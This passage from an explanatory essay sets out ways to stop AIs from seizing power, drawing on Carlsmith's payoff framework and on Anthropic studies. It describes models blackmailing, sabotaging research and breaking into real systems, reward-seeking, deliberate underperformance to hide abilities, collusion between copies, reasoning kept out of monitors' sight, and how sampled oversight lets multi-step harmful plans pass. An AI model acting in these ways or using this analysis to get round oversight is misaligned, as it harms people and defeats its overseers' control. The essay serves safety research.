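| People halve its chance of success | 60% | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Neither a better job nor an inhibition alone is enough to stop the AI with a 90% chance of seizing power. With both, success is worth only 70 to it, less than the 80 it already has, so it would cooperate even if it were certain to win. Halving its chance of success also stops it, but only while security holds.

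Real failures can also have causes of both kinds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes break-ins by the company's models to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Proper isolation would have kept the models in the first three incidents off the internet, and a strong enough objection to attacking real systems would have stopped the attacks even with internet access.

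### Paying an AI to cooperate

Raising the value of the best non-rogue option means giving the AI something it wants, and its developers may not know what that is. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), Carlsmith suggests offering things that are useful for many goals, such as time on a secure computing cluster or some say over what happens to future copies of the model. Developers could also save a copy of the AI and promise to reward it once they have better tools for working out what it values. They can also learn about an AI's goals from how it responds to an offer, for example if an AI that claims it only wants to help users accepts free computing time and does something bizarre with it.

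An AI may want some things that developers could easily provide. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider satisfying such wants, even ones they never meant the AI to have, because refusing gives the AI a needless reason to work against its developers. The leading example is an AI that seeks reward, meaning the score it gets in training. The proposal applies only if people have not caught the AI behaving dangerously, and if giving it what it wants would not make it less useful or substantially risk making it more ambitious.

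A reward helps only if it improves the best non-rogue option more than the best rogue one. Suppose a developer gives the AI in the base example a benefit worth 20.

- If the AI keeps the benefit whatever it does, then cooperating, succeeding and failing all become better by 20, and the threshold stays at 60%.
- If it loses the benefit by going rogue, the threshold rises to 80%.
- If the benefit is a legal protection that covers even AIs that people have caught misbehaving, it is still worth 20 after a failed attempt. It adds nothing after a successful takeover, because the takeover has swept away the legal system. The threshold rises to 75%.

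Carlsmith points out that a benefit, such as the legal protection, doesn't have to depend on good behaviour. But many benefits can depend on it, especially if people reward something they can check. An AI that admits to deliberately doing badly on a test can prove it by doing the test properly. People might also promise to find out later, with better tools, which AIs had cooperated, and to reward them.

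Some rewards make a takeover easier. In the base example, an AI with a 55% chance of success would cooperate. If its reward were computing power that raised this chance to 85%, it would go rogue, even though its threshold for doing so had risen to 80%.

How much people would have to offer an AI to keep it from seizing power depends on its goals and on any competing offers. An AI that is risk-averse about resources might accept little, while one with vast long-term ambitions might want a large share of the world. Carlsmith adds that a group of rebellious AIs could make a competing offer. If that offer raised the value of successfully going rogue from 100 to 120, people would have to raise the value of the best non-rogue option from 60 to 72 to keep the threshold at 60%. A strong enough AI could also take whatever people were offering, so he expects rewards to work best on earlier, weaker systems.

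### Making the promise credible

An AI that doubts a promise will discount it. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that it will ever receive a benefit worth 20, the promise raises the value of its best non-rogue option to only 70.

According to Carlsmith, people have to make sure they will give an AI the rewards they promise, and they have to provide the AI with enough evidence of this. An AI company can usually keep a promise about how it will treat a model next week, but a promise about the next few decades depends on laws and institutions surviving a period of rapid change, though legal rights for AIs might let courts enforce some of it. Long-term goals are the ones most likely to make takeover attractive, and short-term rewards may do little to advance them.

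Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about giving an AI evidence that a promise is sincere, when it is, because a capable AI will tend to be good at working out what is true. The main difficulty is that developers control nearly everything a model reads, and they often lie to it. They invent companies, emails and opportunities to misbehave to see what it will do. In one experiment, Anthropic promised to deploy a model and have it spend at least three-fifths of its time coding, as thanks for revealing its true goal. As far as Carlsmith knows, the company never did. A model that learned of this would have good reason to distrust the next offer.

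Invented scenarios are one of the few safe ways to find out how a model behaves, so developers can't easily give them up. A partial solution is to reserve one channel of communication for real offers and never lie through it. Carlsmith also suggests recording promises in public documents that would be hard to fake, and giving lie-detector tests to the people who make them. A company that had kept many small promises would have better evidence that it keeps its word than one making its first offer to a model it already suspected.

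### Teaching an AI to object to the path

Training can change an AI's attitude to the acts themselves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The obvious method, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI resisted temptation, reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

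Another method trained the model on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Although these examples looked much less like the test, three million tokens of them (a token is a short piece of text) worked as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier dilemmas. The resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

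Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its behaviour.

Inhibition may explain only part of these results. In a sample of its reasoning, the trained model rejects blackmail as unethical, but it also accepts that the company's new leaders have the right to replace it. In the formula, the objection to blackmail raises I, while accepting replacement raises N by making the honest option less bad for the model. Which of the two changed more hardly matters for preventing blackmail. It would matter if the model later had a chance to gain power when nobody was threatening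 it, because accepting replacement might not stop it from taking that chance.

Other evidence suggests that what a model has already read affects what it learns from examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had studied first. So a developer who sees a model copy good behaviour can't assume that the model has learned the intended reason for it.

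**How well the training generalises.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on those dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic about alignment training in general, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

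The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the methods that worked best and had seen others fail. They also list several limits, including that they ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. Anthropic had used the methods on every production model from Opus 4.5 onward, but later Claude models still broke into real organisations' systems.

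In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith explains why better testing can't fully solve this problem. Developers can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over to see whether it refuses, so they have to infer what it would do from situations where a mistake would be harmless. People make similar inferences about one another. Carlsmith is confident, for example, that his best friend wouldn't kill him, though the friend has never had the chance. But developers understand AIs less well, and an AI might behave well in tests to get a chance to take over. Harmless tests also become scarcer as AIs improve, since a model that was persuasive enough could be dangerous even to talk to.

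His approach is to train an AI to follow instructions in safe situations, check that it isn't faking compliance, and study what could make it behave differently when the danger is real. People would then instruct it not to go rogue. He thinks this step is relatively easy, because escaping or attacking people would clearly violate almost any reasonable set of instructions.

**Drawbacks of broad inhibitions.** Broad inhibitions can get in the way of ordinary work. For example, a rule against acquiring resources might stop an assistant from asking for the budget it needs. Inhibitions that are too broad can also make an AI less safe. Suppose training makes the AI in the base example dislike the path to power by 30, but also makes it dislike parts of its ordinary job, so that the job is now worth only 40 to it. Its threshold is then 40/70, or about 57%, slightly lower than before the training.

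This drawback may be avoidable for narrow faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to devise training against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced each fault while largely preserving the model's general ability, and they outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But public benchmarks could already measure these faults, and no comparable benchmark can show how a model would respond to a real opportunity to seize power.

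An inhibition also protects only against paths that involve the act it covers. In the earlier example of an AI with two plans, the AI gave up the plan whose value its dislike reduced by 30, and chose one with a smaller payout of 80 that involved nothing it objected to. If its best non-rogue option had been worth 80, it would have had nothing to gain from either plan. A better alternative reduces what the AI would gain from every plan, including those nobody has thought of.

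### Limiting permissions and the chance of success

Developers can give an AI only the tools and information its task requires, pass parts of the work to weaker AIs they trust more, and secure the computers it runs on. These measures can reduce both the AI's chance of success if it tried to seize power and how much power it would gain. Cutting the payout in the base example from 100 to 75 raises the threshold to 80%.

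Restricting an AI usually reduces the useful work it does, and sometimes makes it less content. Suppose an AI values a successful attempt to seize power at 100 and a failed one at 0, and new restrictions reduce its chance of success from 70% to 55%. That would be enough to stop it if its job were still worth 60 to it. But if the restrictions also prevent it from doing things it cares about, and the job is now worth only 50, it will still go rogue.

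Oversight can lower an AI's chance of seizing power without taking away its tools, but people can't check everything. Carlsmith calculates that if a plan requires five harmful actions and people check one action in a thousand, the plan has about a 99.5% chance of escaping inspection. Checks can also come too late if the AI finishes before anyone responds. Trusted AI reviewers would be cheaper and faster than people. Using another copy of the same AI as the reviewer is riskier because the copies might collude.

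Reading what a model writes may also become a less effective form of oversight. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

Developers can look for weaknesses by asking people or other AIs to attack their defences, testing each stage separately so that nobody completes a real escape. Carlsmith considers this essential but inconclusive, since an AI may find a way out that an equally clever attacker missed. A superintelligent AI might also use strategies that no human could think of or recognise. He therefore doubts that people could contain one without help from trusted AIs that were better than humans at this work.

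A safeguard the AI doesn't know about can stop an attempt to seize power but can't discourage one. Publicising strong defences would do more to discourage the AI from trying, though the details could help it get around them.

### Why not make failure worse

Threatening an AI with something terrible if it fails would also raise its threshold, but less efficiently than improving its best non-rogue option. To raise the threshold in the base example from 60% to 80%, people could improve that option by 20, or they could lower the value of failure by 100. The threat would also do little to deter an AI that was almost certain to succeed.

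Carlsmith opposes such threats mainly for other reasons. He thinks AIs could well have interests that matter morally. People would create them, control their motives and options, and then threaten them, perhaps without letting them opt out. He thinks any punishment should at least meet the standards people apply to one another, such as proportionality and humaneness, and that even those may be too low. He also fears a future in which powerful agents threaten each other. Carrying out a threat means using power only to make someone else worse off, and he considers this one of the worst ways the future could go wrong. If people threaten AIs first, AIs may later do the same to people.

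He doesn't object in the same way to withholding a reward. A customer who catches a plumber trying to steal from him can stop paying without trying to hurt the plumber. Retraining an AI after it misbehaves isn't necessarily a threat either, even if the AI dislikes it, because the developers may be trying to correct the fault rather than frighten the AI. But an AI that wants to keep its goals may not find those reasons reassuring.

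### Getting good work as well as safety

An AI that never goes rogue may still do its job badly, so Carlsmith adds a requirement to his comparison. He calls the AI's best option for doing the task as people want the *best elicited option*. The AI must prefer this option both to going rogue and to every harmless way of doing the job badly. He assumes that the AI can do the task well, so the only question is whether it chooses to.

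Suppose an AI values doing its research carefully at 60 and doing it carelessly at 65, because careless work leaves more computing time for something it prefers. It won't go rogue if its chance of success is below 65%, but it will be careless. Giving it a reward worth another 10 for either kind of work raises its threshold to 75% without improving the research. Rewarding only careful work raises the value of that work to 70, so the AI does it well and its threshold is 70%. This requires someone who can tell careful research from careless, which may be hard when the AI knows more than its supervisors.

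Stricter limits can also conflict with the requirement that an AI do its best work, since they can deny it the tools it needs. Poor work is usually easier to correct than an escape, but an AI can also underperform deliberately as part of an attempt to gain power, for example by hiding its abilities so that people guard it less carefully.

His longer-term plan depends on early AIs doing good work. He expects rewards and restrictions to become less effective as AIs grow stronger, so he wants people to use these tools on early systems and have those systems help develop a mature science of shaping AI motivations. An early AI that didn't rebel but did careless safety research could leave people relying on the same rewards and restrictions when a much stronger AI arrived.
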